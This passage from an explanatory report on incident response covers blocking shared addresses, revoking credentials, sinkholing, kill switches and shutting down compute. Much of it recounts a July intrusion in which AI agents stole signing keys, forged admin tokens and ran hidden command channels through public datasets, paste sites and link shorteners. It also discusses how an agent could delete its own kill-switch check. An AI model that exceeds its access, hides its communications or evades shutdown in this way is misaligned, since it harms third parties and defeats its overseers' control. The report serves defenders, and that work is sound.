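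To measure the effects, Giotsas and Fayed (2025), in *One IP address, many users*, built a classifier at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. To find examples of shared addresses, they traced network routes from more than 9,000 volunteer-hosted measurement devices, searched public address records for names that suggested sharing, and collected the addresses of VPNs and proxies, which also pool many users. This gave them over 200,000 carrier-shared addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. They trained the classifier on the variety and volume of traffic from each address and its neighbors. It was right 98% of the time on addresses held back from training, although that figure depends on the accuracy of the labels they had assembled.

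Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from carrier-shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. Bots don't explain the difference, since the median share of automated requests was almost the same for both groups (4.8% and 4.7%) and the average was lower for shared addresses (7% against 13.1%). Sharing is especially common in Africa and parts of Asia, where providers have few addresses for their many users, so the same security rule restricts people there more.

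Suppose, for example, that 400 households share an address, and 60 people behind it are using a shop's website at the same time. One of them is running an attack. The other 59 send two requests a minute each, or 118 in total, which alone exceeds the shop's limit of 100 requests a minute from any address. The attacker adds 300 requests a minute, so the shop sees an address whose traffic is 72% malicious, although 59 of its 60 users are innocent. If the shop blocks the address for a day, it shuts out 399 innocent households along with the attacker's.

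The shop would do better to limit each logged-in account to 100 requests a minute, which would stop most of the attack and affect nobody else. If its visitors don't log in, it can block only traffic that also matches a second indicator, such as the attack's distinctive pattern of requests. Paine and colleagues recommend combining indicators because two imprecise ones can be convincing together. They also recommend retiring outdated indicators.

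Blocks that remain after an attacker has moved on are a bigger problem when the attacker changes addresses every few seconds. The 11 addresses in the Sysdig case belonged to a Cloudflare service that runs customers' programs, so blocking the whole range could have cut off other customers' programs. If they had been carrier-shared addresses with 400 households each, a day-long block would have cut off 4,400 households to stop an attacker that had used the addresses for 22 seconds.

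## Revoking credentials, certificates and API keys

Revoking a credential makes the systems that used to accept it refuse it. This affects far fewer bystanders than blocking an internet address, because an address may serve hundreds of households, while a credential usually belongs to one person or program. The issuer only needs to know that someone other than the rightful holder has the credential, or that someone has misused it. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that certificate issuers and browser makers have agreed on for website certificates, define a private key as compromised once an unauthorized person has learned it or had access to it, regardless of who that person is.

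Exposed credentials can sometimes be revoked before anyone has stolen them. OpenAI says that on July 10 one of its agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for other agents to use. Anyone who had noticed them earlier could have reported them. The code-hosting company GitHub now has a tool for revoking leaked GitHub tokens wherever they are found.

### How revocation works for each kind of credential

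An API key is a long random string. The service that issued it looks it up with every request, so once the service's staff delete the record, the next request fails. Many access tokens are instead short statements that the issuer signs cryptographically, such as "this is the invoicing service, and it may read files until 3 p.m." Any server can check the signature without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but a server may accept a revoked token until it expires.

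A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular website or software maker. The owner keeps the matching private key, and anyone who steals it can pose as the owner. The authority can't recall copies of the certificate, so it publishes a list of revoked certificates and may also answer queries about individual ones.

Signed tokens and certificates all depend on an issuing key, which produces the signatures.

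| Credential | How defenders revoke it | What may still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| API key or password | Delete or disable the issuer's record of it | Sessions and tokens that the intruder has already obtained with it |
| Session or access token | End the session, or add the token to a list of refused ones | A signed token, on any server that doesn't check the list |
| Certificate | Publish the revocation | The certificate, in programs that don't check; software that the thief has already signed |
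| Issuing key | Replace it and make every server stop trusting the old one | Nothing that relies on the old key, but honest users lose their credentials too |

### How long a stolen credential stays useful

The exposure window, meaning the time for which a thief can use a stolen credential, has four parts:

exposure window = detection time + decision time + propagation time + remaining life of tokens already issued

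Detection time runs from the theft until someone learns of it. Decision time is how long the staff then take to order the revocation. Propagation time is how long the order takes to reach every server that accepts the credential. The fourth part covers signed tokens that servers accept until they expire. If the stolen credential expires before anyone revokes it, the time from theft to expiry replaces the first three parts.

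Suppose an intruder steals a one-hour token ten minutes after its issue. Very quick defenders take five minutes to detect the theft, five to decide to revoke the token and five to spread the order. If the servers don't check a list of revoked tokens, the token still has 35 minutes to run, and the window is 5 + 5 + 5 + 35 = 50 minutes. Slower defenders would have had the same result. If the servers do check a list, they reject the token once the order has spread, and the window is 15 minutes.

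Suppose the intruder steals a 90-day key on its tenth day and can exchange it for one-hour tokens. Detection takes 48 hours, the decision two hours and propagation 15 minutes, and the intruder's last token runs for another hour, so the intruder has access for 51.25 hours. If nobody notices the theft, the key works for its remaining 80 days. If the company notices but waits a week to learn the culprit's identity, about as long as it took in the Hugging Face case, the added decision time extends the intruder's access to about 219 hours without making the revocation more effective.

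Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage when detection is slow. They help less against an intruder as fast as the one in the Sysdig case, or one that controls a machine that keeps receiving new tokens. At Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, the agents' script copied a machine's temporary credentials whenever it started there, so the agents could have collected new ones until someone removed the agents. Some tokens also last much longer, such as the year-long ones that the agents got OpenAI's own Artifactory service to issue them on July 9.

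### Deadlines for certificates in 2026

Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, a certificate authority must revoke an ordinary website certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has compromised the private key. If it has evidence that the certificate was misused, it has up to five days, although it should try to act within 24 hours. The limit is seven days for a certificate that lets a subordinate authority issue others, presumably because revoking that certificate can disable every certificate beneath it.

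Anyone can report a problem, and the certificate authority must accept reports around the clock and send its preliminary findings within 24 hours. When it chooses a revocation date within the limit, it may consider who is complaining. For example, a police report about an illegal website should carry more weight than a shopper's complaint about undelivered goods. The listed factors do not include who stole the key.

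The weak point of revoking a certificate is that programs may keep accepting it. The certificate authority must update its revocation list within 24 hours of recording a revocation, but the rules only advise browsers and other programs to check the list. The authority's answers to individual queries can remain valid for up to ten days, so a program that stored a "good" answer just before the revocation may keep relying on it. McPherrin (2026) writes for the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, that revocation is unreliable and leaves many users exposed until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days.

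Certificate authorities are therefore moving to shorter lifetimes. A website certificate issued since March 15, 2026 can last at most 200 days. The maximum falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Most certificates from Let's Encrypt still last 90 days, but its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets a maximum of 45 days by February 2028. Let's Encrypt has also offered 160-hour certificates to all its customers since January 2026.

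Certificate authorities don't have to revoke certificates that last seven days or less. *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13* (webhosting.today, 2026) explains that these certificates don't need to carry revocation information either. If a thief takes the private key on the first day, visitors whose software ignores revocation are exposed 30 times as long with a 200-day certificate as with a 160-hour one. For visitors whose software does check, the short certificate can be worse, because the authority may let it run for the full 160 hours but would have to revoke the longer one within 24 hours of getting evidence of the theft.

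### Stuxnet

Software makers also sign their programs with certificates. Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment, included drivers signed with certificates stolen from two hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron. According to a timeline from UT Austin, a driver with Realtek's signature dates to January 25, 2010, the malware was first reported on June 17, and VeriSign, which had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it on July 16. The attackers could use the certificate for at least 172 days, 143 of them before the first report. A driver with JMicron's signature turned up the day after the revocation. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet* (2010) reports that VeriSign had revoked JMicron's certificate too by July 22.

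Analysts still did not know who had stolen the certificates. Securelist's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates* suggested that ordinary criminals had stolen them with a Trojan (a malicious program disguised as a harmless one), then used or resold them. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* also raised the possibility of an insider, because both companies seemed to have offices in the same Taiwanese science park. Press reports later linked Stuxnet to the American and Israeli governments. VeriSign is an American company, so knowing the culprit might have made its decision harder.

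The revocations only stopped the attackers from signing anything new. According to Securelist, Stuxnet's existing drivers still loaded without a warning. Realtek's and JMicron's legitimate drivers also kept working, and both companies received new certificates. To stop the copies already in circulation, defenders needed other measures, such as blocking the files or patching the flaws Stuxnet used.

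### Two mass revocations in 2025

In August 2025, intruders used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, a Salesloft chatbot application that the companies had connected to Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts to between August 8 and at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. Customers had to reconnect the two services, and Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's alert that day didn't mention the stolen tokens. Six days later, Google still described the hackers as unidentified and tracked them as UNC6395.

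The revocation came at least two days after most of the damage. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that the intruders had been in Salesloft's development platform between March and June, so identifying them in August would not have shortened the longest delay. The revocation was also too narrow. On August 28, Google found that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read messages in a few accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

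Knowing how the intruders behaved was more useful than knowing their names would have been. Larsen and colleagues had seen them search the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys, so customers knew to look for secrets in their own Salesforce records and revoke those too. Otherwise, an intruder who had lost the Drift token could have come back with a cloud key pasted into an old support request.

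Shai-Hulud, a worm that GitHub learned about on September 14, 2025, used stolen credentials to spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) explains that the worm searched an infected machine for credentials, logged in to npm as the developer and published infected versions of that developer's packages. It compromised more than 500 packages. CISA did not name a culprit, but it told organizations to replace all their developers' credentials immediately. The worm had also posted credentials in public repositories, where anyone could take them, so developers would have had to replace them all even if the police had arrested its author that day.

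GitHub, which runs npm, removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained the worm's indicators. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), it announced that it would retire an old type of npm token. On December 9, 86 days after it first heard of the worm, GitHub revoked every remaining token of that type, stolen or not. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked* (2025) says a developer's login now produces a token that lasts two hours, and tokens that can publish packages last at most 90 days.

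The delay gave legitimate users time to prepare. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) had explained in November how to switch to the new tokens, but the company still had to restore an old login method temporarily because removing it caused compatibility problems. A gradual schedule suits a weak type of token that many legitimate programs depend on, but it would be far too slow for a key that an intruder is using. The change also did not end this kind of attack. Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, has described a later worm named "Shai-Hulud: The Third Coming" that again infected every npm package its victim could publish.

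### When the intruder can issue new credentials

Revoking individual credentials fails if the intruder has the key used to issue them, because the intruder can make new ones. On July 13, OpenAI's agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. The agents that made themselves administrators again on July 19 used a copy of that key, so revoking every existing token would not have stopped them. OpenAI had to replace the key or stop using the service, and it eventually removed Artifactory from its research environment.

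On July 12, the agents used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token and download a private file. The company's cleanup therefore had to cover signing keys as well as the stolen passwords and tokens.

A flaw in the service that issues credentials can let attackers obtain new ones, as a stolen key can. On June 26, the agents exchanged a forged token for a genuine administrator token from Artifactory. If OpenAI's July 5 repair had only revoked the agents' credentials, they could have obtained more. Defenders should secure the issuing system and replace its keys before relying on any narrower revocation.

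In 2011, an intruder broke into the issuing systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. DigiNotar found 128 fraudulent certificates in a routine check on July 19 and revoked them immediately. It revoked another 129 on July 21 and 75 more on July 27. But *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports that the intruder had also issued a certificate for Google's sites on July 10 that did not appear in DigiNotar's records. DigiNotar didn't revoke it until August 29, after a user in Iran noticed a browser warning. By then it had been used for weeks in an operation to intercept traffic to Google. The final investigation report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), counted 298,140 affected addresses, almost all in Iran.

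On September 1, DigiNotar found a way to revoke certificates that it couldn't list. Its server had been returning "good" for unknown certificate numbers, and DigiNotar changed the response to "revoked". This protected only people whose software checked certificates with the server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates and tampered with logs, and could have made certificates that looked identical to legitimate ones. Industry standards therefore required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate the affected authorities had issued, and required software makers to stop trusting those authorities.

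This seriously harmed legitimate users. The Dutch government relied on DigiNotar for its online services, and IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the company's certificate business as finished. The investigators later found several traces leading to an intruder in Iran. Spying on Iranians was one possible motive, but according to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*, the hacker claimed to be taking revenge on the Dutch government for failing to prevent the Srebrenica genocide. The certificates were untrustworthy whichever motive was real.

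Since December 2025, the CA/Browser Forum has required each certificate authority to declare that it has a plan for mass revocation and tests that plan every year. The plan must cover how to contact customers and replace their certificates.

### Revoking one key or closing the account

Revoking a key locks out its owner as well as the thief. The owner can avoid an outage by issuing a new key and moving its programs over before revoking the old one, but the thief's copy works in the meantime. When an intruder is using the key, the owner should usually revoke it first and accept the outage. If the alarm turns out to be false, issuing a new key restores service.

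Closing a customer's whole account is more serious, and the provider does need to know something about the culprit before doing it. Suppose the model vendor in the invented freight case sees an attack coming through one of the contractor's API keys. If a thief has stolen the key, revoking it cuts off the thief, and the contractor can create another. Closing the account would also stop the contractor's legitimate work. But if the contractor's own agent is the attacker, revoking one key achieves little, because the contractor can give the agent a new one, or the agent may be able to create one itself if it has access to the account settings.

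The vendor therefore needs to know whether the attack comes from the account holder or from someone who has stolen a key. This is a narrower question than who the account holder is, which can take much longer to answer. While the vendor investigates, it can revoke all the account's keys and issue no new ones until the customer confirms through a separate channel that the problem is under control.

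GitHub introduced two similar controls in June 2026. A company's administrators can revoke all of one user's credentials at once. On npm, an account that could do a lot of damage becomes read-only for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to respond. If the change was legitimate, the owner can't publish for up to three days but keeps the account.

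## Sinkholing and kill switches

Revoking credentials shuts an intruder out of accounts, but the machines it has already compromised may still follow its commands. In sinkholing, defenders redirect the command channel to a server of their own, called a sinkhole, so that those machines contact it instead of the attacker. This requires knowing how the machines find their instructions, but not who writes them.

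### How a sinkhole works

Malicious programs often reach their command server through a domain name, so that the attacker can move the server without updating every infected machine. Defenders exploit this in five steps.

1. An infected machine looks up the domain in the domain name system, the internet's directory, to get the server's address.
2. The directory refers the request to a name server, which the domain's owner chooses. Whoever controls the domain therefore controls the answer.
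3. Defenders take control of the domain. If nobody owns it, they register it. If the attacker owns it, they need a court order or the help of the company that manages it.
4. The defenders' name server gives the sinkhole's address as the answer.
5. The machine connects to the sinkhole, which logs the visit and sends no orders.

The logs are useful too, because they show where the infected machines are. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes all this as routine. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who wrote it, had registered several thousand command domains in the previous year and used the logs to help notify victims and assist the police.

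Anyone may register a domain that nobody owns. Taking one from its owner requires more authority, but the culprit doesn't necessarily have to be named. Microsoft got a restraining order over one group of domains while suing unidentified defendants listed as "Does 1 to 5". The main danger is to bystanders who use the same domain. When Microsoft seized domains from the company No-IP in 2014, it cut off many of No-IP's legitimate customers.

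A sinkhole doesn't clean the infected machines or close the hole the attacker used to get in. It also misses any program that doesn't look up the domain name. Hugging Face found that at one point in the July intrusion, an agent had trouble with name lookups and rewrote its networking code to use a fixed address. Redirecting the domain would not have affected that connection.

### Conficker and the arithmetic of generated names

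An attacker who relies on one domain can lose control of every infected machine when defenders take it. Some programs therefore use a domain-generation algorithm, a formula that turns the date into a list of domain names. The attacker runs the same formula, registers one of the names for a coming day, and waits for the machines to connect. Defenders who extract the formula from a copy of the program can also work out the names in advance.

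Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in late 2008, worked this way. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, says it generated about 250 domain names a day. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) gives 500, presumably because two versions were in circulation and each had its own list. Researchers at first bought the names as ordinary customers, under eight endings such as .com and .cn, which cost thousands of dollars a day. At $10 a name, for example, buying 500 names a day would cost about $1.8 million a year, while the attacker would need to buy only one.

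Security companies, domain registries and academics then formed the Conficker Working Group. The registries could block names instead of selling them, which removed most of the cost. Zeigast reports in *Conficker Sinkhole* that the defenders' name servers at the sinkhole sent the worm's calls to a web server.

On March 4, 2009, researchers discovered a version of Conficker that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) says the names were spread over 110 endings, many of them national ones such as .cn. Each ending would average about 455 names a day, nearly as many as the researchers had been buying in total. The difficulty was now diplomatic, and the Conficker Working Group (2010) recalls having less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries.

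Blocking nearly all the names on a list this long isn't enough. Suppose each infected machine tries 500 of the day's 50,000 names at random, and the defenders block 99% of the list. If the attacker registers the remaining 500 names for $5,000, more than 99% of the machines will try at least one of them that day. If the defenders miss only one name, 1% of the machines will try it. With a million infected machines, that is 10,000, and if the worm also lets machines communicate directly, those 10,000 could pass new instructions on to the others.

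A new version of the Conficker worm used peer-to-peer communication, in which infected machines exchange data without a server. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, dates this to February or March 2009 in its *Conficker Summary and Review*. ICANN also reports that another version became active in April on machines that were already infected.

The working group kept most of the names out of the hands of Conficker's author without knowing who the author was. Microsoft was offering a $250,000 reward at the time. The group learned more from the worm's code, where it could see the author adapting to its methods. The group considers its biggest success to have been preventing the author from gaining control of the infected machines. That seems somewhat generous, because the author could evidently still change the software on many of them. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*, which quotes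 the group's report, notes that nearly a million computers had updated to the 50,000-name version.

### The WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It began spreading at about 8 a.m. UTC on May 12, 2017, and hit hospitals across Britain. That afternoon Hutchins ran a copy on a test machine, saw it try to contact an unregistered domain, and registered the domain as he normally would.

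Hutchins had assumed the domain was part of a command channel, but WannaCry tried to connect to it before encrypting anything and closed if the connection succeeded. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) mentions several theories about why it made this check. Hutchins thinks it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some test environments return an address for every domain, even ones that don't exist, so an answer from an unregistered domain would suggest that a researcher was watching. Once Hutchins had registered the domain, every copy that could reach it got an answer and closed.

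That evening an employee told Hutchins that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Hutchins checked by running WannaCry again, and nothing happened. He then made the domain unreachable from his test machine, and the program encrypted the files. The employee was wrong, but someone could easily write a program that starts encrypting when its domain is registered. Before defenders respond to a malicious program's connection attempts, they should find out what it does when it gets a response.

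The kill switch also reversed the usual advice to block domains that malware contacts. A company that blocked this domain would have removed its own protection, because WannaCry ran whenever the connection failed. Hutchins had to keep the sinkhole reachable, and its servers came close to their maximum load that day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped ensure that nobody mistook the sinkhole's servers for the criminals'.

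Registering the domain stopped that version from encrypting more computers that could reach the domain. Hackaday's *Global Cyber Attack Halted* (2017) points out that machines already encrypted stayed encrypted. Unpatched machines also remained open to any version without the domain check, as Hutchins warned at the time. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that by May 15 a new sample was using a different domain, which the company registered. The US government did not publicly blame North Korea until December.

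Virus Bulletin argues that somebody was bound to register the first domain, because researchers do this all the time. That is probably right, so the registration was less accidental than in the popular story, though the domain's effect was lucky.

### Botnets taken down in 2026

Defenders still take over command channels without publicly naming a suspect. In March 2026, American investigators seized the domains and virtual servers of four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the botnets consisted of millions of hijacked routers, web cameras and similar devices that flooded targets with traffic. The government did not name the people who controlled the botnets.

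Sality, which dates from 2003, was harder to sinkhole because it had no central server. Its infected machines passed instructions to one another, and each kept a list of "super peers", publicly reachable machines that relayed the instructions. According to SecurityWeek, super peers that stayed online gained reputation in these lists, while those that went offline lost it and eventually dropped out. The security company CrowdStrike worked out these rules, removed the real super peers from the lists and inserted its own sinkholes.

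CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) dates the takeover of the Sality botnet to August 31 and counts more than 15,000 infected machines. Authorities in four countries also acted against domains from which the machines could have downloaded new malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* names no operator. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that nobody was arrested, although CrowdStrike believes the group works from Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. That belief might help a prosecutor, but for the takeover CrowdStrike needed to understand how Sality's machines chose which peers to trust.

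If an attacker has several channels, defenders have to cut them all at once, because the attacker can use any surviving channel to direct the machines to a replacement. CrowdStrike describes doing this to Gameover Zeus, a botnet that used both generated domains and peer lists. Defenders took over both while others disrupted the operator's servers, so that the operator could not respond in the first few hours.

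Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, had four channels. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* explains that one of them stored the addresses of command servers in transactions on the Solana blockchain, a public record that is hard to delete. Such a record is of little use to the attacker once the servers are gone. Plushcap's *Disrupting Glassworm*, a summary of CrowdStrike's account, says that CrowdStrike, Google and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation disrupted all four channels on May 26, 2026.

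### What an AI attacker depends on

Unlike a conventional bot, which does little without orders, an AI agent can decide for itself what to do next. But it still needs a model, tools and computing power, and defenders may be able to cut off its access to any of these.

| What the agent may depend on | Who could cut it off | How the agent or its operator could get around this |
|---|---|---|
| A model on a provider's servers | The provider, by disabling the key or account | Switch providers, or run an open-weight model |
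| A command domain or server | The domain registry or hosting company | Send messages through public services |
| Accounts for storing files and messages | The service that hosts them | Open new accounts or use stolen ones |
| Payment for servers or model use | The card issuer or cryptocurrency exchange | Use accounts that somebody else is paying for |

Nobody in the middle column needs the culprit's name. They need to know which key, domain, account or payment the attack is using.

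Cutting off an agent's access to a hosted model is the closest equivalent to sinkholing a command server. The agent's software sends the result of each action to the model and gets back the next one, so without the model it has nothing to carry out. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a November 2026 case in which an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exposed such a dependency. The agent uploaded a credential-stealing program, disguised as a model, to Hugging Face. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds later and published the agent's API key and database password. The key's issuer could then have revoked it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, but the account had already reappeared under a new name with a second malicious model.

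### Command channels on public services

In the July intrusion, the agents sent commands through a public Hugging Face dataset instead of setting up their own command server. Once they could run code on Hugging Face's machines, they installed a script that fetched a file of commands from the dataset every five seconds. The script ran any new commands and uploaded the results to the dataset, where the agents collected them. OpenAI notes that the agents therefore never had to contact the compromised machines directly.

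The agents also used a service for capturing web requests, which was their main channel, and put programs on paste sites, where anyone can post text. They hid compressed data in the revision histories of public datasets. noze describes a message format, with a sequence number and a checksum, that worked equally well in a web address, a dataset or the text of an error message. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) examined two of the agents' public repositories, covering less than nine hours of the intrusion, and found four different command-channel programs.

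This traffic was spread across multiple domains that also served large numbers of legitimate users. Hugging Face called the command channel "self-migrating" because it moved from one public service to another.

The services had to find the accounts and files before they could close or delete them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents used a link shortener to create almost a million links, each containing a fragment of code and pointing to the next. The investigators reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other payloads from these fragments. The links were still public more than two months after the attack. Closing accounts can also hurt bystanders, because the agents had picked up other users' leaked credentials.

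Hugging Face had one option that resembled a sinkhole. It controlled the site that hosted the dataset, so it could have replaced the command file with one containing an exit command. The script would then have exited within seconds on every machine still polling that dataset. But the agents would have noticed that the results had stopped, and they had other channels. On July 13, Hugging Face instead cut the compromised machines' network access, which affected all the channels at once.

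In *The Great Escape*, a study for the security group Cisco Talos of the OpenAI agents' methods, Fetterman (2026) explains that the agents improvised with public services partly because of restrictions in their test environment. Attackers who deploy groups of agents deliberately tend to build their own infrastructure, which leaves fewer public traces. That infrastructure may also be easier to sinkhole once defenders find it, because redirecting a domain that only the attacker uses harms no one else.

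### Agents with nothing to redirect

Sinkholing works best when many compromised machines depend on a few domains or peers that defenders can predict. If the agents communicate through public services, defenders have to find and close the accounts they use, and may never find them all. Sinkholing can't stop an agent that runs an open-weight model on the machine it occupies, keeps its files there and takes no orders. Such an agent may still attack others over the network, but it doesn't depend on any channel that defenders could cut off.

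WannaCry was already close to this design. It spread from machine to machine without instructions. If it hadn't checked for a domain, defenders would have had nothing to register and would have had to rely on patching and isolating machines. An AI agent could look for another flaw after the patch, but a capable model needs far more memory and processing power than a worm does. It can't run on a hijacked web camera, so there are fewer places where a self-hosted copy could hide.

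Defenders can't count on finding another accidental kill switch. The one in WannaCry seems to have been a programming mistake, and a different version was circulating within three days. Agents that write new code for each target may also make mistakes, but a flaw in one copy's code might not appear in the next.

A developer could build a kill switch on purpose, and it should work the opposite way from WannaCry's. WannaCry stopped if it got an answer and ran if it didn't, so a broken connection left it running. A deliberate switch should stop the agent unless it regularly receives permission to continue. But an agent that controls its own machine could delete this check, as could anyone who runs an open-weight model. The check is reliable only if it sits outside the agent's control, for example on the servers that run the model.

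## Shutting down compute and withdrawing a model

An AI agent has to run on a machine, and whoever controls that machine can stop the agent without finding its command channel. A shutdown can range from ending a single job to disconnecting a whole country. A wider shutdown doesn't always take more knowledge, since defenders only need to know the location whether they are ending one job or switching off a building. To stop every copy of a model, they need to identify the model and get help from everyone who holds its weights.

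| Scope | What someone must know first | Who can do it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One workload | Which machine the job is running on | The machine's owner or the cloud company | Anyone relying on that job |
| One customer | Which account the attack is using | The model provider or cloud company | The real customer, if a thief is using the account |
| Every copy of a model | Which model it is and who holds its weights | The developer, if nobody else has the weights | All the model's users |
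| One data center | Which building | Its operator or the power company | Every customer with machines there |
| A country's network | Which country | The companies that run its main networks | Everyone in the country and many people outside it |

### One workload or one customer

In the invented freight case, the company that rents out the server could have paused the agent on the first day. It would have needed to know the server's address and the time of the attack, but not the model's name or even that the intruder was an AI. Pausing a job is usually better than ending it, because a paused job keeps its memory, which may hold evidence, and the host can resume it if the complaint turns out to be wrong.

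If the contractor's agent starts a new copy on a second server, the host will have to find and stop each copy separately unless it suspends the whole account. To suspend the account, the host must link the job to it, which billing records should make possible, but it doesn't need to know the customer's real identity.

Stopping the agent does not remove what it has left on other people's machines. If OpenAI had halted the model during the July intrusion, the agents' script on Hugging Face's servers would have kept checking the public dataset for commands, and anyone else with write access to the dataset could have supplied them.

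Defenders who don't know exactly which job is responsible can stop every job that might be. Suppose a laboratory traces an attack to a cluster running 40 jobs and needs three hours to find the right one. If it pauses all 40 during the search, it loses 39 × 3 = 117 job-hours of legitimate computing, but the attacker gets no extra time. A laboratory that owns all the jobs can easily accept that loss, but a cloud company running them for 40 paying customers would find it much harder.

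OpenAI did something similar on July 20. It ended six workloads that the agents had created and reinstalled the machines it knew they had compromised. But it also blocked all runs of the ExploitGym evaluation and began rebuilding the entire cluster, without first working out which runs were harmless.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that now tracks and stops models across its research infrastructure. The system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including training runs and evaluations, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

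The 35 seconds exclude the time it takes to decide, which may be much longer. On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. OpenAI has not said how its staff divided that time. If they spent five hours working out what was happening, the new system would have saved only about half an hour. It would have made no difference in June, when the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run.

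An automatic halt avoids this delay. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's systems now stop a training job when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. In its August report, OpenAI also said it was working on a way to end evaluations if on-call staff don't answer an alert quickly. A false alarm would interrupt some research, but that does little harm when no customers depend on the job.

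Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails, so an agent that crashed it would stop itself and halt a lot of other people's research. With WannaCry's accidental kill switch, a failure would instead have let the worm keep spreading. OpenAI's system can only halt jobs connected to it, so it couldn't stop a copy of the model that someone had stolen and was running elsewhere.

### Every copy of a model

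Even a developer can have trouble finding all the copies of its own model. On July 29, six days after reporting that the whole model family had been shut down, OpenAI found a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) that was still in use but received little traffic. OpenAI controlled the machines and knew which family of models it was looking for, while an outside investigator would have had neither advantage.

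Besides turning off the running copies, OpenAI moved the checkpoints it had found into restricted storage, deleted the copies that researchers had been using, and began changing the encryption keys. It also stopped training and running models derived from the main one, since they might have inherited the same behavior. To withdraw a model, a developer therefore needs a list of that model's copies and of the models derived from it.

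The shutdown that OpenAI describes covers only the research models, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers, also took part in the intrusion. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for treating GPT-5.6 Sol differently. The GPT-5.6 agents in the intrusion had been running with reduced safeguards, unlike the commercial version. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If that result holds outside the test, withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol everywhere would have cut off customers whose version was much less likely to attack infrastructure. To choose the scope of a shutdown, a developer may therefore need to know how the attacking copy was set up as well as which model it was.

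Restarting a model safely takes more knowledge than stopping it. OpenAI could stop its research models before it understood why they had attacked Hugging Face, but it now decides separately for each workload whether a model may run again and under what restrictions. Even its less risky cybersecurity evaluations did not restart automatically.

None of this works for an open-weight model. If the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2 had withdrawn it while Hugging Face was analyzing the attack logs, Hugging Face's copy would have kept working, and so would an attacker's. Knowing which model it is would then help defenders recognize its copies, but they would still have to find and stop each one. *Tracing activity to a model, an account and a developer* explains how investigators identify a model.

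### Government orders to withdraw a model

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The department knew which company and which models it was dealing with, so it had nothing to trace. In late June, the government tried a narrower measure with OpenAI, asking it to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026).

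A bill before Congress would create a power specifically for AI systems that escape control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI identified its models as the intruders. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the sponsors cited the intrusion as an example, but the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

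Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue a shutdown order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognizes four kinds:
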